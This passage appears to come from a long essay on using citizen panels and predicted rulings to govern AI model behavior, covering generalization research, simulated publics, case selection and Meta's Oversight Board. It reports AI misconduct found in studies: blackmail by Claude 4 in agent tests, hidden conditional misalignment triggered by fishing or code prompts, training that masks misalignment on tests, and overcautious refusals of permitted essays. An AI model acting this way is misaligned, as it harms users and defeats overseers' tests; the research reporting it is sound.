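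Other explanations are based on the intention that the examples imply, or on the training process itself. A broad change may be easier to learn than a narrow one, a view that *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) attributes to earlier work. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues tried several training schedules and found no strong example of a model that learned the narrow task equally well but misbehaved less outside it. Domingues and colleagues consider the cause unresolved because the evidence for each explanation comes from different models and data.

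The size of the effect also varies widely. Domingues and colleagues trained eight open models on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of misbehavior outside each dataset's subject. Their score is 0 if training changes nothing and 1 if the model always misbehaves afterwards. Average scores ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, possibly because their training method applied to less of the Qwen model. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that the effect is brittle and can depend on details as minor as the length of the replies.

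A panel's rulings are not deliberately harmful. Reassuringly, when Domingues and colleagues trained models on the same requests with good replies, misbehavior hardly rose. But good training can have side effects that such a test doesn't measure. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (Liu, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which training for more empathy made models more likely to promote conspiracy theories. A panel that asked for warmer replies to grieving users wouldn't expect this side effect.

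Liu and colleagues measured such effects using 66 values from Anthropic's constitution. They trained models on 49 of these values, one at a time, and tested how often each model sided with the other values in a conflict. If a model favors privacy in 60% of conflicts before training on honesty and 70% after, the training has closed a quarter of the gap to 100%, which gives a score of 0.25.

The similarity between two values' written descriptions barely predicted how training on one affected the other, with a correlation of 0.05. Similarity in the model's internal activity when it applied the two values was a better predictor, at 0.45, but a perfect measure of similarity could have reached about 0.89. A developer who reads a panel's principles to see which belong together may therefore get little warning of how training on one will affect the rest.

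### A model that follows every ruling

Suppose a model gives the panel's answer in all 80 cases it was trained on. It will probably treat very similar requests the same way. But the developer can't infer from this which rule the model learned, or even that it behaves well in general on the subjects the panel considered.

A change of setting alone can change a model's answer. Kutasov and colleagues attribute most of Claude 4's blackmail to safety training that consisted almost entirely of ordinary conversations. That training worked well for chat but didn't carry over to agents that use tools. Adding tool descriptions to the conversations helped somewhat, even though the model never needed the tools. If a panel judges only short written requests, its rulings may likewise have little influence on an agent halfway through booking a trip, so the developer should vary the form of the cases as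 well as their facts.

Bad behavior can also appear only when a prompt resembles the training examples that caused it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no harmful answers when users said they were bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were harmful when users said they were bored on a fishing trip. When trained on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% good conversations, the model misbehaved in under 0.4% of answers to ordinary questions, but in 22.3% when asked to format its answer like code.

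Training on good examples afterward can hide the problem without removing it. Wang and colleagues found that 120 examples of correct code almost eliminated the misbehavior on their standard questions. Dubiński and colleagues trained their models on up to 10,000 good conversations after the insecure code, but prompts that resembled code could still bring the misbehavior back. A few bad examples among a panel's rulings could leave a similar weakness, though mistaken rulings would usually be much milder than poisoned recipes.

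Stating a purpose in the training data only partly prevents general misbehavior. Betley and colleagues found no general misbehavior when users in the training data said they wanted insecure code for teaching. Dubiński and colleagues later found that GPT-4.1, after the same training, did misbehave when the test questions also mentioned an educational purpose.

A ruling is also much less useful as a test once it becomes training data. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios similar to its blackmail tests, and the blackmail rate fell nearly to zero. But in situations far from those scenarios, the model misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, a later model trained with the newer methods. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on scenarios this similar to a test can make misalignment harder to detect without greatly reducing it.

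A developer can avoid this by keeping some rulings out of training, but a panel makes few rulings. If a sitting produces 80, and the model trains on 60 and then matches the other 20, the developer can be 95% confident only that the model departs from the panel in fewer than about 14% of such cases. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 unused rulings without a single failure, which is nearly four sittings' worth.

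Those percentages hold only if the test cases are a random sample of the requests the model will meet, and cases that organizers pick for discussion are not a random sample. Even a random sample can miss a rare trigger. If one request in a thousand sets off a failure, 300 random tests will miss it about 74% of the time. ChatGPT receives at least 2,000 messages a second, so at that rate the failure would happen at least twice a second on average.

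## Predicting what a panel would have decided

Even if a developer set aside many rulings to test a trained model, most situations would still have no ruling. Some researchers therefore propose using a language model to predict the missing judgments. A developer would give it the panel members' past answers, or a description of each member, and ask what they would say about a new case. The idea predates ChatGPT. *Generative Social Choice*, by Fish, Gölz and colleagues, describes earlier work on "virtual democracy", in which a program learns people's preferences about dilemmas in areas such as kidney exchange, predicts how they would judge each new one, and combines the predictions into a decision.

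A prediction is a claim about particular people, so someone can check it by asking them. But "what the panel would have decided" can mean several things, and a model may predict one well and another badly.

### Three targets

The simplest prediction target is a person's present opinion, which a survey can measure. A harder target is the opinion that person would hold after deliberating, which a deliberative poll is meant to reveal, according to *DeliberationBench* (2026). The last target is the group's decision, which also depends on how the group combines its members' opinions.

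Sometimes all three give the same answer. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026) uses a 2017 deliberative poll on whether South Korea should resume building two nuclear reactors. Among members who took a side, 57.0% wanted to resume at the start and 59.2% at the end, and the panel recommended resuming. A good survey on the first day would have predicted that decision, but a first-day survey in the poll on humanitarian aid to North Korea would have missed the majority that emerged.

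A group's decision can be easier to predict than its members' opinions if errors about individual members cancel out. Suppose 60 of 100 members want a model to answer a request, and a predictor is right about 80 of the 100. If it misjudges 12 supporters and 8 opponents, it predicts 56 votes for answering and the right decision. If all 20 people it misjudges are supporters, it predicts 40 votes and the wrong decision. A single language model that plays all 100 members could easily err in one direction.

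### A proof that assumes perfect predictions

Social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting, usually deals with a fixed list of options. Fish and colleagues extend it to statements that nobody has written yet, in a method they call generative social choice. The method aims to produce a short list of statements that fairly represents a group's range of opinion. It uses a language model to predict how highly a given person would rate a given statement (a discriminative query) and to write a new statement that a chosen number of people in a group would all rate as highly as possible (a generative query).

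With 100 people and five statements, every 20 people are entitled to one statement. The process works as follows:

1. The generative query finds the statement whose 20th-highest rating is as high as possible.
2. The discriminative query identifies the 20 people who would rate it highest. The process assigns them to that statement and sets them aside.
3. The process repeats both steps with the remaining 80 people, then 60, 40 and 20.

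Fish and colleagues prove that the result satisfies balanced justified representation. Under this condition, no group of 20 or more people can all rate some other statement at, say, 5 or higher while each of them rates their assigned statement below 5.

To see why, suppose such a group exists. At the start of the first round in which the process sets aside any of its members, the whole group is still available, so there is a statement that at least 20 of the remaining people rate 5 or higher. The generative query must return that statement or one that does at least as well. Everyone the process sets aside in that round, including any member of the group, therefore rates their statement 5 or higher, which contradicts the complaint.

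The model predicts every rating used in this argument, because the participants never see the new statements while the process runs. The proof guarantees fairness only if those predictions are correct. If the model overestimates how much someone would like a statement, that person can end up with one they reject.

Fish and colleagues therefore tested the predictions separately. They asked 100 US residents to write about abortion at length and rate five example statements on a seven-point scale. They then gave GPT-4o each person's written answers and four of the five ratings, and it predicted the fifth. Its predictions were off by 0.93 points on average. When two real ratings differed, it put them in the right order 86.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It did almost as well when both ratings were of the same statement (83.3%), so it could distinguish between people, not just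 between popular and unpopular statements.

They then generated five statements from these people's opinions and showed them to 100 new people. After the researchers matched 20 people to each statement, 84 of the 100 said their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally". These are real ratings, so the result doesn't depend on the predictions being right. But 78 people said the same about five statements that GPT-4o had written directly, without the voting process, so the process may have added little.

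The accuracy test is encouraging for new statements on a topic that people have already written about. It doesn't show whether GPT-4o could have predicted the same people's views on AI glasses. The process also describes a disagreement without resolving it. Three of the five statements supported abortion rights, one opposed them and one took a middle position, so the statements wouldn't settle what an AI model should do if it had to choose.

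In some conversations, describing the disagreement is enough. In *Social Choice Foundations for Simulation-Augmented Generation*, Kraiczy, Milli and colleagues (2026) consider a model that consults simulated people before answering a contested question, such as whether a country should have mandatory military service. It might select ten of 1,000 simulated people, ask for their views and write an answer that reflects them. The researchers prove that a fairly small random sample can approximately represent a very large population, but the guarantee weakens as the gap between simulations and real people grows. Their experiments measured representation only against the simulations, because they didn't have real people's ratings. If all 1,000 simulations made the same mistake, the ten would misrepresent the public even if they represented the simulations perfectly. A balanced range of views is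 also little use to someone who needs one answer, such as a parent outside a locked bathroom.

### Agents that deliberate for people

Another proposal gives each person a representative. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) discusses "digital twins", AI models that represent a citizen's political preferences and can take part in political processes for them. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026), researchers from Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago had such agents deliberate with each other. They compared three procedures with 746 American participants, each of whom tried all three:

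- In direct discussion, the participant debated with four AI agents that played other people.
- With pluralistic agents, an AI agent interviewed the participant and then spoke for them in the debate.
- With a single AI, one model interviewed the participant and wrote the policy alone, also using four mock interviews.

In each case, the task was to divide a budget among four AI safety priorities. For privacy, these were consent for the use of personal data, limits on government surveillance, less data collection, and personal ownership of data.

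Participants liked direct discussion best and the single AI least. Anthis and colleagues report that the agents recovered 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the two, and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness. The figure for satisfaction depends on how one measures it. This table gives each procedure's advantage over the single AI in standard deviations:

| Measure | Pluralistic agents | Direct discussion | Share of the gap recovered |
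|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness questionnaire | 0.25 | 0.30 | 82% |
| Satisfaction questionnaire after each procedure | 0.26 | 0.38 | 68% |
| Comparison of all three at the end | 0.33 | 0.57 | 58% |
| Satisfaction ratings during each procedure | 0.08 | 0.20 | 40% |

"Direct" discussion also involved no other humans. Participants split evenly when asked to compare agents with a discussion among people, but none of them had tried such a discussion.

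Participants generally agreed that their agent had represented their opinions accurately, but this doesn't show that the agent decided as they would have. The researchers didn't test whether the same person would have made the same concessions in the same debate. Participants also changed their minds, with their preferred budgets moving by an average of 13.9 percentage points when an agent spoke for them and 15.4 points when they took part themselves. Some of that movement may come from answering the same question twice, but an agent that argues for what someone said in an interview may be defending a view the person no longer holds by the end of the debate.

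The budget task is also unlike most rulings on AI behavior. A ruling on when a model should help someone open a lock has more in common with the task in an earlier experiment, where simulated people wrote rules in ordinary language for governing swarms of AI agents. They agreed so easily that all 1,000 discussions ended at the earliest possible round. The researchers switched to budgets because more money for one priority means less for another.

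Budgets did let them measure influence. They ran 5,947 debates among agents for simulated people and compared each person's preferred budget with the group's. If someone wants to split the money 40/30/20/10 and the group chooses 25/25/25/25, the group has allocated a fifth of the money differently, so the similarity score is 80 out of 100. Agents had more influence if their instructions told them to write longer messages or be less cooperative. Asking for specific numbers and speaking later also helped, and agents that ran on Claude Opus 5 had more influence than those on four other models. The outcome therefore depends partly on whose agent has better instructions or a better model. Limits on message length and a random speaking order could reduce this problem, but people on a human panel have the advantage of being able to notice when one member is talking too much.

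### Predicting present opinions

Simulated people are much less accurate when a model has only their background to work from. Jang and colleagues gave six models the profiles of 640 fictional Koreans, balanced by sex, age, education and region, and asked eight two-option questions from national surveys, such as whether to put the environment or economic growth first. The models missed the real percentages by 23 to 31 points on average.

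A forecaster who predicted an even split on every question would have been off by only about nine points. GPT-6-sol, the study's main model, identified the more popular option on just five of the eight questions and matched the direction of differences between demographic groups in only 49 of 110 comparisons. When the researchers used the original questionnaires, two simulated people from the same demographic group chose the same pair of options 46–47% of the time, compared with 4–8% for real people. A simulated panel would therefore contain much less disagreement than a real one.

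GPT-4o probably did better on abortion because it had each person's own words and ratings to work from. But even a person's own words may not be enough on an unfamiliar topic. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) describes DeliberationJudge, a small model that reads someone's written opinion and predicts how they will rate a summary of many people's opinions. The researchers trained it on ratings from ten topics, including tipping, tariffs and health care. They then tested it on new ratings from those topics and on two new topics, phones in schools and flexible work. The table gives the correlation between predicted and real ratings:

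| What people rated | Ten familiar topics | Two new topics |
|---|---|---|
| How well the summary represents their view | 0.47 | 0.20 |
| How informative it is | 0.44 | 0.05 |
| How neutral it is | 0.49 | 0.14 |
| Whether policymakers should use it | 0.38 | 0.23 |

The model had the raters' opinions on the new topics too, so the drop suggests that much of what it had learned about ratings was specific to the old topics. A version of GPT-4.1 trained on the same data also did worse on the new topics, with correlations between about zero and 0.16. Two topics are too few to show how large the drop would usually be. But the rulings a panel hasn't made are mostly about subjects it never discussed, and a test on familiar topics would make predictions about those subjects look much better than they are. CoVal's rubrics have a similar limit, since they were tested only on prompts that already had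 a rubric.

### Predicting deliberation and its outcome

To predict a deliberated opinion, a model must also know how new information would change someone's mind. Wali and Tayyab (2026), in *Before You Poll with LLMs*, tested this with data from America in One Room, a weekend of deliberation among American voters. Five models played the participants and answered questions before and after reading a balanced briefing. On questions about supporters of the other party, with a scale from 0 to 10, hostility changed as follows:

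| Who answered | Change in hostility |
|---|---|
| Real participants | −0.21 |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.50 |
| DeepSeek V3 | +0.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −1.04 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −1.36 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −1.42 |

GPT-5.1 moved in the wrong direction, DeepSeek hardly moved, and the other three moved five to seven times too far. The comparison is not quite fair, because the real participants also talked to each other and questioned experts, while the models only read. But the models' changes don't seem to come from weighing the arguments. When Wali and Tayyab replaced the briefing with Wikipedia articles on subjects such as pasta, gardening and chess, the characters played by GPT-5.1 and Gemini became 0.75 points less hostile, more than three times the effect of the real weekend.

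These models are no longer new, but more recent ones also failed on the Korean reactors. Jang and colleagues built 498 agents for each of six models, using the age, sex, province, occupation and party of real people who had answered the first survey. The agents read summaries of both sides' arguments and debated in groups of six. The table shows the share who wanted to resume construction, among those who took a side:

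| Stage | Real panel | Range across six models |
|---|---|---|
| First survey | 57.0% | 28.7–89.0% |
| After information | 59.3% | 34.0–63.3% |
| After discussion | 59.2% | 30.6–49.1% |

All six simulated panels ended with a majority for halting construction, which didn't match the real outcome. This happened even though every model gave the correct outcome when the researchers asked about it directly.

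The debates had little effect on the result. When the researchers reran the same agents without letting them see each other's contributions, the final shares differed by at most nine points. In another test, they showed agents an argument against their current position and labeled it as something the agent had said earlier. Between 81% and 93% switched sides. A transcript in which agents answer each other politely and change their minds can therefore look like deliberation even if exchanging arguments had little effect on them.

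This was a single decision, and the real panel had three days with experts and moderators. Five facts about each person is also very little information. A model given a long interview with each member might do better, but nobody has yet shown that such a model can predict a real minipublic's decision on a subject the members haven't discussed.

### Knowing what matters but not how much

Models do better at predicting which facts will influence people. Arbel (2025), in *The Generative Reasonable Person*, repeated three studies of how ordinary people judge what is reasonable, using nearly 10,000 simulated decisions. Courts need such judgments because many legal rules refer to what a "reasonable person" would do or understand.

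In one of the original studies, people judged how negligent someone was for failing to take a precaution that could have prevented an accident. The researcher varied how many people usually take the precaution and whether it was cheap enough to be worthwhile. Arbel had seven models answer as 99 fictional people. Each answer came from a new session with no memory of the others, so a model couldn't adjust its answers to make them look consistent. On a 21-point scale, these changes made the person seem more negligent by the following amounts:

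| Change to the case | Real people | Models |
|---|---|---|
| 90% of people take the precaution, not 10% | 4.98 | 9.71 |
| The precaution is cheap enough to be worthwhile | 1.1 (not significant) | 4.41 |

Both people and models gave more weight to common practice than to cost, and six of the seven models did so individually. Legal textbooks emphasize cost, so the models probably weren't just repeating them. Arbel found similar agreement in the other two studies. For example, people and models both rated hidden fees in a contract as more enforceable than fair.

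But common practice affected the models' judgments roughly twice as much as people's, and cost affected them four times as much. For people, common practice mattered about 4.5 times as much as cost, and for the models only 2.2 times. Arbel counts a model as aligned with people if its judgments move in the same direction as theirs, which is a sensible test of whether it has noticed a factor. A ruling also requires weighing the factors against each other. In the lock example, a model could know that public information favors answering and that a wish to leave no mark favors refusing, and still give the wrong answer because it misjudges how much each matters.

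These predictions could still help organizers draw up the list of factors for a panel. Jang and colleagues suggest a similar use for simulated debates, in which agents nearly doubled the number of distinct reasons they gave as the debates went on. People could examine arguments they might have missed, without assuming that the public holds them in the same proportions. The researchers had no data on the arguments real people make, so they couldn't test this use.

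### Whether a predicted ruling has authority

Suppose a model predicts that 80 of 100 panel members would want it to help the parent outside the bathroom, and it helps. Even if the prediction is right, no member has considered the case, heard the objections or taken responsibility for the answer. People who disagree with a minipublic's ruling have some reason to accept it, because a fair cross-section of the public decided after hearing both sides. A prediction doesn't give them that reason, just as a lawyer's forecast of a judgment doesn't oblige anyone to pay damages.

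The usual reply is that the realistic alternative to a predicted ruling is no public input at all. No panel can rule on every message, so the company's staff or the model will decide anyway. Arbel makes this argument about courts, using the example of a television advertisement that appeared to offer a fighter jet for Pepsi points. The judge had no evidence of how the teenagers the ad was aimed at understood it, but ruled that no reasonable person would have taken it for a genuine offer. If she had had simulated judgments, she could have checked her intuition against them. She could still have overruled them, but she would have had to explain why. Arbel wants courts to consult such predictions as they would a dictionary, without treating them as final. Anthis and colleagues add that agents could take part in discussions of confidential information that a company can't share with the public.

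This reply is persuasive only if the prediction is better than the staff's own guess. None of these studies made that comparison, and on the Korean survey questions a simple guess of 50% was much closer than the simulations. A poor prediction can also be worse than none. If a company says that a simulated public chose a rule, the decision seems to have support that nobody gave, and it is less clear whom to blame than if the company had said its staff chose it. Cheap predictions might also make companies less willing to pay for real panels.

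Predicted rulings therefore seem acceptable as evidence for whoever decides a case, but not as precedents. The developer should label them as predictions and replace them when a panel rules on the case. It should also keep them out of the stored rulings it uses to make further predictions, since errors there spread to new decisions.

People could also give predictions some authority by checking them. Fish and colleagues recommend that in high-stakes settings, participants vote on both the generated statements and their own, and that organizers adopt the list only if the votes reveal no large group with a justified complaint. This leaves the final decision to people but requires a vote on every question. Wali and Tayyab would instead hold a small deliberative poll in each field and compare the model's predictions with the results before relying on it there.

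A panel could go further and authorize predictions within one field after seeing how often they were wrong, but it would again have too few rulings to judge by. Suppose a full panel spent 40 hours ruling on eight cases drawn at random from the field. If a model predicted all eight rulings correctly, the panel could be 95% confident only that the model would be wrong in fewer than about 31% of cases in that field. If the model correctly predicted 80 rulings from groups of ten, that limit would fall to about 4%, but on contested questions many of those rulings would be a matter of luck.

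## Finding unsettled situations and choosing what to deliberate next

If a panel can make only eight or 80 rulings in a sitting, the choice of cases matters a lot. A ruling on a case the developer's rules already settle adds almost nothing. Organizers need a way to find unsettled situations and a way to choose among them, because there will be far more than any panel can discuss.

### Disagreement as a sign of a gap

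To count the requests for which no retrieved precedent gives the right answer, a developer with a store of rulings would first need to know the right answers. The stress test that produced the board-meeting request avoids this requirement by comparing models with one another. Zhang and colleagues reason that if a specification leaves a choice open, models receive inconsistent signals in training and then choose differently. Their approach resembles "query by committee", an older machine learning technique that uses disagreement among several models to find uncertainty.

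For each pair of values, an AI model wrote a neutral request and two more in which the user leans heavily toward one of the values. After discarding refusals and incomplete attempts, the researchers had over 410,000 scenarios. For each scenario and each of its two values, Claude 4 Opus described a range of possible responses, from 0 (extremely opposed to the value) to 6 (extremely in favor). A model then placed the twelve models' responses on both scales. The disagreement score for a scenario *x* is

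*D*(*x*) = max(SD₁, SD₂)

where SD₁ and SD₂ are the standard deviations of the twelve scores on each value. One of the values in the board-meeting request is task adherence. If six models write the paragraph as asked and score 5, while six mostly decline and score 1, the standard deviation is 2. The researchers treated 1.5 or more as high disagreement, which guarantees that at least two models are three or more points apart. A single model that scores 6 when the other eleven score 3 produces only 0.83, so the measure tends to pick out real splits.

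Of about 300,000 scenarios, over 220,000 divided at least one pair of models, including the roughly 70,000 that divided most of the models.

### Disagreement and breaches of the specification

To find out whether these splits reflect problems in a written document, the researchers checked five OpenAI models against OpenAI's Model Spec. Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each read the whole document and judged every response. A response counted as flagged if at least two of the three judges found it non-compliant or couldn't tell. Each row of this table comes from 1,000 scenarios:

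| Scenarios | No model flagged | At least one flagged | All five flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 76.1% | 23.9% | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among all twelve models | 39.3% | 60.7% | 3.6% |
| High disagreement among OpenAI's models | 17.9% | 82.1% | 5.1% |

The third column would probably rise even if the Spec were perfectly clear, since five very different responses are more likely to include a bad one. The last column is more informative because varied responses should make it more likely that at least one model gets it right, yet all five failed together more often. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that the Spec itself is flawed, and they found examples in which its rules conflict. Giving out risky information may break a safety rule, but refusing someone who may be a researcher breaks the rule to "assume best intentions". Selecting scenarios by disagreement also saves work.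 To find 50 scenarios that all five models fail, a reviewer would have to read about 4,500 random ones, but only about 1,000 on which OpenAI's models disagree.

The judges are a weak point because they agree only moderately. Any two of them gave the same verdict on 68–77% of responses. They flagged 40% of responses on average, and judges who flagged that share at random would agree 0.4² + 0.6² = 52% of the time. Fleiss' kappa is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. With average agreement of 72%, it is (0.72 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52), or 0.42. The results therefore depend on how the verdicts are combined. In the scenarios with the most disagreement, all five models failed 9.7% of the time by majority vote, but 49.4% of the time if one judge's objection was enough.

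Some of the judges' disagreements would make good cases for a panel. In one, a parent with religious objections asks for a homeschool science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the model writes it. The judge o3 accepted the response because everything in it was true. Claude objected that leaving out two well-established theories sacrifices accuracy. Clarifying the Spec's wording would first require deciding whether this kind of omission is acceptable, which is a question about values.

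Other disagreements between models don't need a panel. When an undecided voter asked whom to vote for, GPT-4.1 named Joe Biden and Grok 4 named Kamala Harris. If the rules already require neutrality, the developer should fix the model. A sensible procedure would send a scenario to a panel only if careful readers disagree about what the rules require.

### What the search misses

Models can also agree and all be wrong. Every OpenAI model refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. Zhang and colleagues count this as a breach, because the Spec tells models to present views from anywhere on the spectrum of opinion and to write a tobacco company's business plan without moralizing. Someone could defend the refusals for accuracy's sake, but either way, a search for disagreement would have missed this case because the models' scores barely differed. Models that learned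 from similar text and rules will share many such blind spots.

The scenarios are also deliberately hard, so they don't represent ordinary use. They include too few of the most dangerous requests because safety measures stopped the generating models from writing many of them. A search based on conflicts between values may also miss a fact that nobody thought to include, such as a blind person's reasons for wearing AI glasses.

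### Picking cases that differ from each other

After removing near-duplicates, the researchers still had 43,960 scenarios with high disagreement among the twelve models. At 80 rulings per sitting, panels would need about 550 sittings to rule on them all. Choosing 80 at random would be quick, but many might concern the same few popular subjects.

The *k*-center method spreads the choices out. It represents each scenario *i* by an embedding *h*ᵢ and looks for a set *T* of *k* scenarios that makes the following distance as small as possible:

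maxᵢ min_{j∈T} ‖*h*ᵢ − *h*ⱼ‖

This is the distance from the worst-covered scenario to the nearest chosen one. Finding the best set is too slow for large collections, so the researchers started with a random scenario and repeatedly added whichever one was farthest from all those already chosen. The resulting distance is at most twice the smallest possible.

Suppose four scenarios lie on a line at 0, 1, 2 and 10, and a panel has time for two. The shortcut always includes the one at 10, while a random choice would leave it out half the time. When the researchers removed duplicates from the contested scenarios, they also multiplied distances by disagreement scores, so that the more contested of two similar scenarios tended to be kept.

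They stopped the unweighted version once the next scenario was within 0.4 of one already chosen. In two scenarios about that far apart, a parent asks whether to take a startup job with 70-hour weeks, as chief executive in one and as co-founder in the other. One ruling could probably cover both. But embeddings would also place shaving an elder's beard close to shaming the elder, and *k*-center would then drop one of the two as a duplicate. *k*-center also favors unusual requests, even ones nobody will ever send, because they are far from all the others.

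### Frequency, stakes and uncertainty

Organizers will therefore want to consider how often a situation arises, how much harm a wrong answer would do, and how unsure they are of the right one. The following table shows scores from 0 to 10 on each factor for three invented cases, along with their averages when the factors are weighted equally and when one factor is counted three times.

| Case | Frequency | Stakes | Uncertainty | Equal weights | Frequency × 3 | Stakes × 3 | Uncertainty × 3 |
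|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A user wants a board paragraph without caveats | 9 | 3 | 4 | 5.3 | **6.8** | 4.4 | 4.8 |
| A parent wants to open a locked bathroom door | 1 | 10 | 6 | 5.7 | 3.8 | **7.4** | 5.8 |
| An agent could pay a non-refundable deposit | 6 | 4 | 9 | **6.3** | 6.2 | 5.4 | **7.4** |

Each case ranks first under some set of weights. The bathroom door case moves from last to first when the weights favor stakes instead of frequency.

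Ranking cases by expected harm still requires a value judgment, although multiplying real quantities looks more objective. The expected harm per week is the number of requests, times the chance that the current answer is wrong, times the harm of a wrong answer. Suppose there are 100,000 board paragraphs a week with a 20% chance of error, and 20,000 deposits with a 50% chance and three times the harm. If a misleading paragraph counts as 1 unit of harm, they score 20,000 and 30,000. Suppose there are also 100 bathroom doors with a 30% chance of error. They come last if a wrong answer is 500 times as bad as a misleading paragraph (15,000) and first if it is 2,000 times as bad (60,000). Traffic data can't supply that multiplier, but a panel could set it at the start of a sitting, before choosing its cases.

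Neither calculation includes how many similar requests a ruling would settle. In the locked-door example, changing one fact, whether the method was public, raised the share of similar requests that the ruling settled from 9.5% to 95%. After choosing a subject, organizers should still look for the version of the case whose ruling would settle the most requests.

### Checking whether a short list represents everyone

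Participants can propose cases themselves, but someone must then cut hundreds of proposals down to a few. Deliberative polls face this problem when small groups propose questions for a panel of experts. In *Question the Questions* (De, Gelauff and colleagues, 2025), researchers from Meta, Stanford and other universities checked whether the final lists of questions represented the participants.

Their test is called justified representation. If *n* participants share *k* questions, any group of at least *n*/*k* people with similar interests deserves one of them. A list fails if every member of such a group values the same missing question more than any of them values anything on the list. The researchers find the largest group, of any size, with this preference and divide its size by *n*/*k*, so a result of 1 or more is a failure. They estimate how much someone values a question by its similarity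 to the question that person proposed.

The study examined twelve sessions from three deliberative polls, and the moderators' lists failed in six. Three of these failures were narrow, with groups of seven or eight people just over the limit. The worst list, from a session of Meta's 2023 forum on generative AI, scored 2.23. Participants had proposed 293 questions for a list of 11, so a group of about 27 people deserved a question, but a group of roughly 60 had reason to complain. Random lists from the same session averaged 1.27. The moderators' list for a session of Meta's 2024 forum also failed, with a score of 1.27. An algorithm that picked the best list from the participants' own questions scored between 0.24 and 0.53 in all twelve sessions, and lists written by GPT-4o scored below 1 on average in nine.

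Similarity between two questions is a rough guide to what people care about, and De and colleagues could not check it with the original participants. The audit also covered the questions participants put to experts, not the proposals they rated, which the organizers had chosen beforehand. Organizers could apply the same test to a list of cases for a panel, but it protects only groups that are large enough. When 100 people choose eight cases, a group needs at least 13 members to be entitled to one. The list could therefore pass even if it left out an urgent concern that a few blind members had about AI glasses.

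### Who sets the agenda

When a developer picks the prompts, participants may answer freely and still never get to discuss the subjects that matter most to them. A company that earns more when people chat longer has little reason to ask whether its model should encourage a lonely user to log off. Subjects can be left out without any censorship, because staff may choose cases they find difficult and overlook those where they are confident and the public would disagree.

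The developer can't just hand the agenda over, though, because it alone sees what people ask its model. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, suggests two devices from public law for rules on AI, a fixed schedule for amendments and a right to petition the authority for a change and receive a response. Both would let outsiders raise a subject the developer would rather avoid.

Organizers could also divide the list by source. Of 80 cases, 20 might come from the developer, 20 from users' complaints, 20 from the panel's members and 20 from a random sample of traffic, with private details removed. Only the random cases could provide a rough estimate of the share of traffic that past rulings cover, because the others are handpicked. If past rulings already settle 12 of the 20 random cases, coverage is about 60%, with a margin of error of 21 points.

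### The Oversight Board

Meta's Oversight Board reviews the company's decisions to remove or keep posts on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. It has issued rulings continually since January 2021. Its members are experts rather than a cross-section of the public, and Meta pays for it through a trust. Under its charter (Oversight Board, 2023), the board chooses its own cases and looks for those with the greatest potential to guide later decisions. A panel of members hears each case, aims for consensus and publishes its reasons. Earlier rulings are "highly persuasive" in similar cases but are not binding precedent.

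The Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) counts 558,235 appeals, including eight cases that Meta referred, and 65 decisions, or one decision for about every 8,600 appeals. A ruling on a post binds Meta unless carrying it out could break the law, but it has little direct effect on other posts. If Meta finds "identical content with parallel context", the charter requires it to analyze whether it can feasibly apply the decision there too. Meta's *Oversight Board cases* says the company will apply the decision where this is technically and operationally possible. Context matters because one person may share a violent video to condemn it and another to celebrate it.

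This works fairly well for social media, where thousands of people may post the same video. It would do very little for an AI model, because two users rarely have the same conversation. Even the tenant's and the parent's conversations about locked doors would count as different content.

The Board's influence spreads much further through its general recommendations. In a 2022 case about a video of a sexual assault in India, it asked Meta to make an exception for certain posts that raise awareness of such abuse. Over three months starting in December 2024, Meta identified more than 15,000 posts that met the new criteria, so a recommendation from one case affected posts the Board never saw.

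But Meta may decline the Board's recommendations, though it must respond publicly within 60 days. The Board says that Meta has implemented, is working on, or says it already does 74% of the 317 recommendations made since 2021. Published information confirms full or partial implementation of only 107, about a third. Engadget's *Oversight Board says Meta's rules for AI deepfakes are consistently and fundamentally inadequate* reports that Meta has not agreed to many of the Board's recent recommendations on labeling AI-generated videos. *The Meta Oversight Board and the Empty Promise of Legitimacy* points out that even the Board's binding decisions have force only as long as Meta accepts them. A panel on AI behavior would be in the same position unless a law or contract required the developer to follow its decisions.

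A critic quoted in Dawn's *Facebook board admits frustrations in oversight work* (2025) said effective oversight would have to be "a lot bigger and a lot faster". Larger caseloads are possible. Appeals Centre Europe, which reviews EU users' disputes with social media platforms, received more than 24,000 cases in the year to March 2026, and over half were eligible. Where it could review the content, it disagreed with the platform 59% of the time. This suggests that complaints are a good place to look for mistakes, although 59% isn't the platforms' overall error rate, because people mostly appeal decisions they think are wrong.

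### Courts for AI

*Public Constitutional AI* (Abiri, 2024) proposes that citizens help write an AI constitution and then ratify it, and that a public "AI Court" interpret it. Anyone who believed a system had violated a principle could file a case. The court would apply the constitution and earlier rulings, then add its decision to a public repository. Developers of powerful models would have to train them on the latest constitution and case law, and independent auditors could check the results.

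In Abiri's example, a lending model turns down qualified applicants from some minority neighborhoods more often than white applicants with similar finances. The court finds discrimination, and later models learn from the ruling. A model could also cite the precedents behind a decision, and users could argue that those precedents don't apply.

Abiri accepts that developers can't constantly retrain deployed models, so a ruling would mainly affect new models. But a ruling could take effect sooner with Chen and Zhang's method, which Abiri draws on. The method searches a store of precedents when a new case arrives, and a developer could add a ruling to that store the day it is made.

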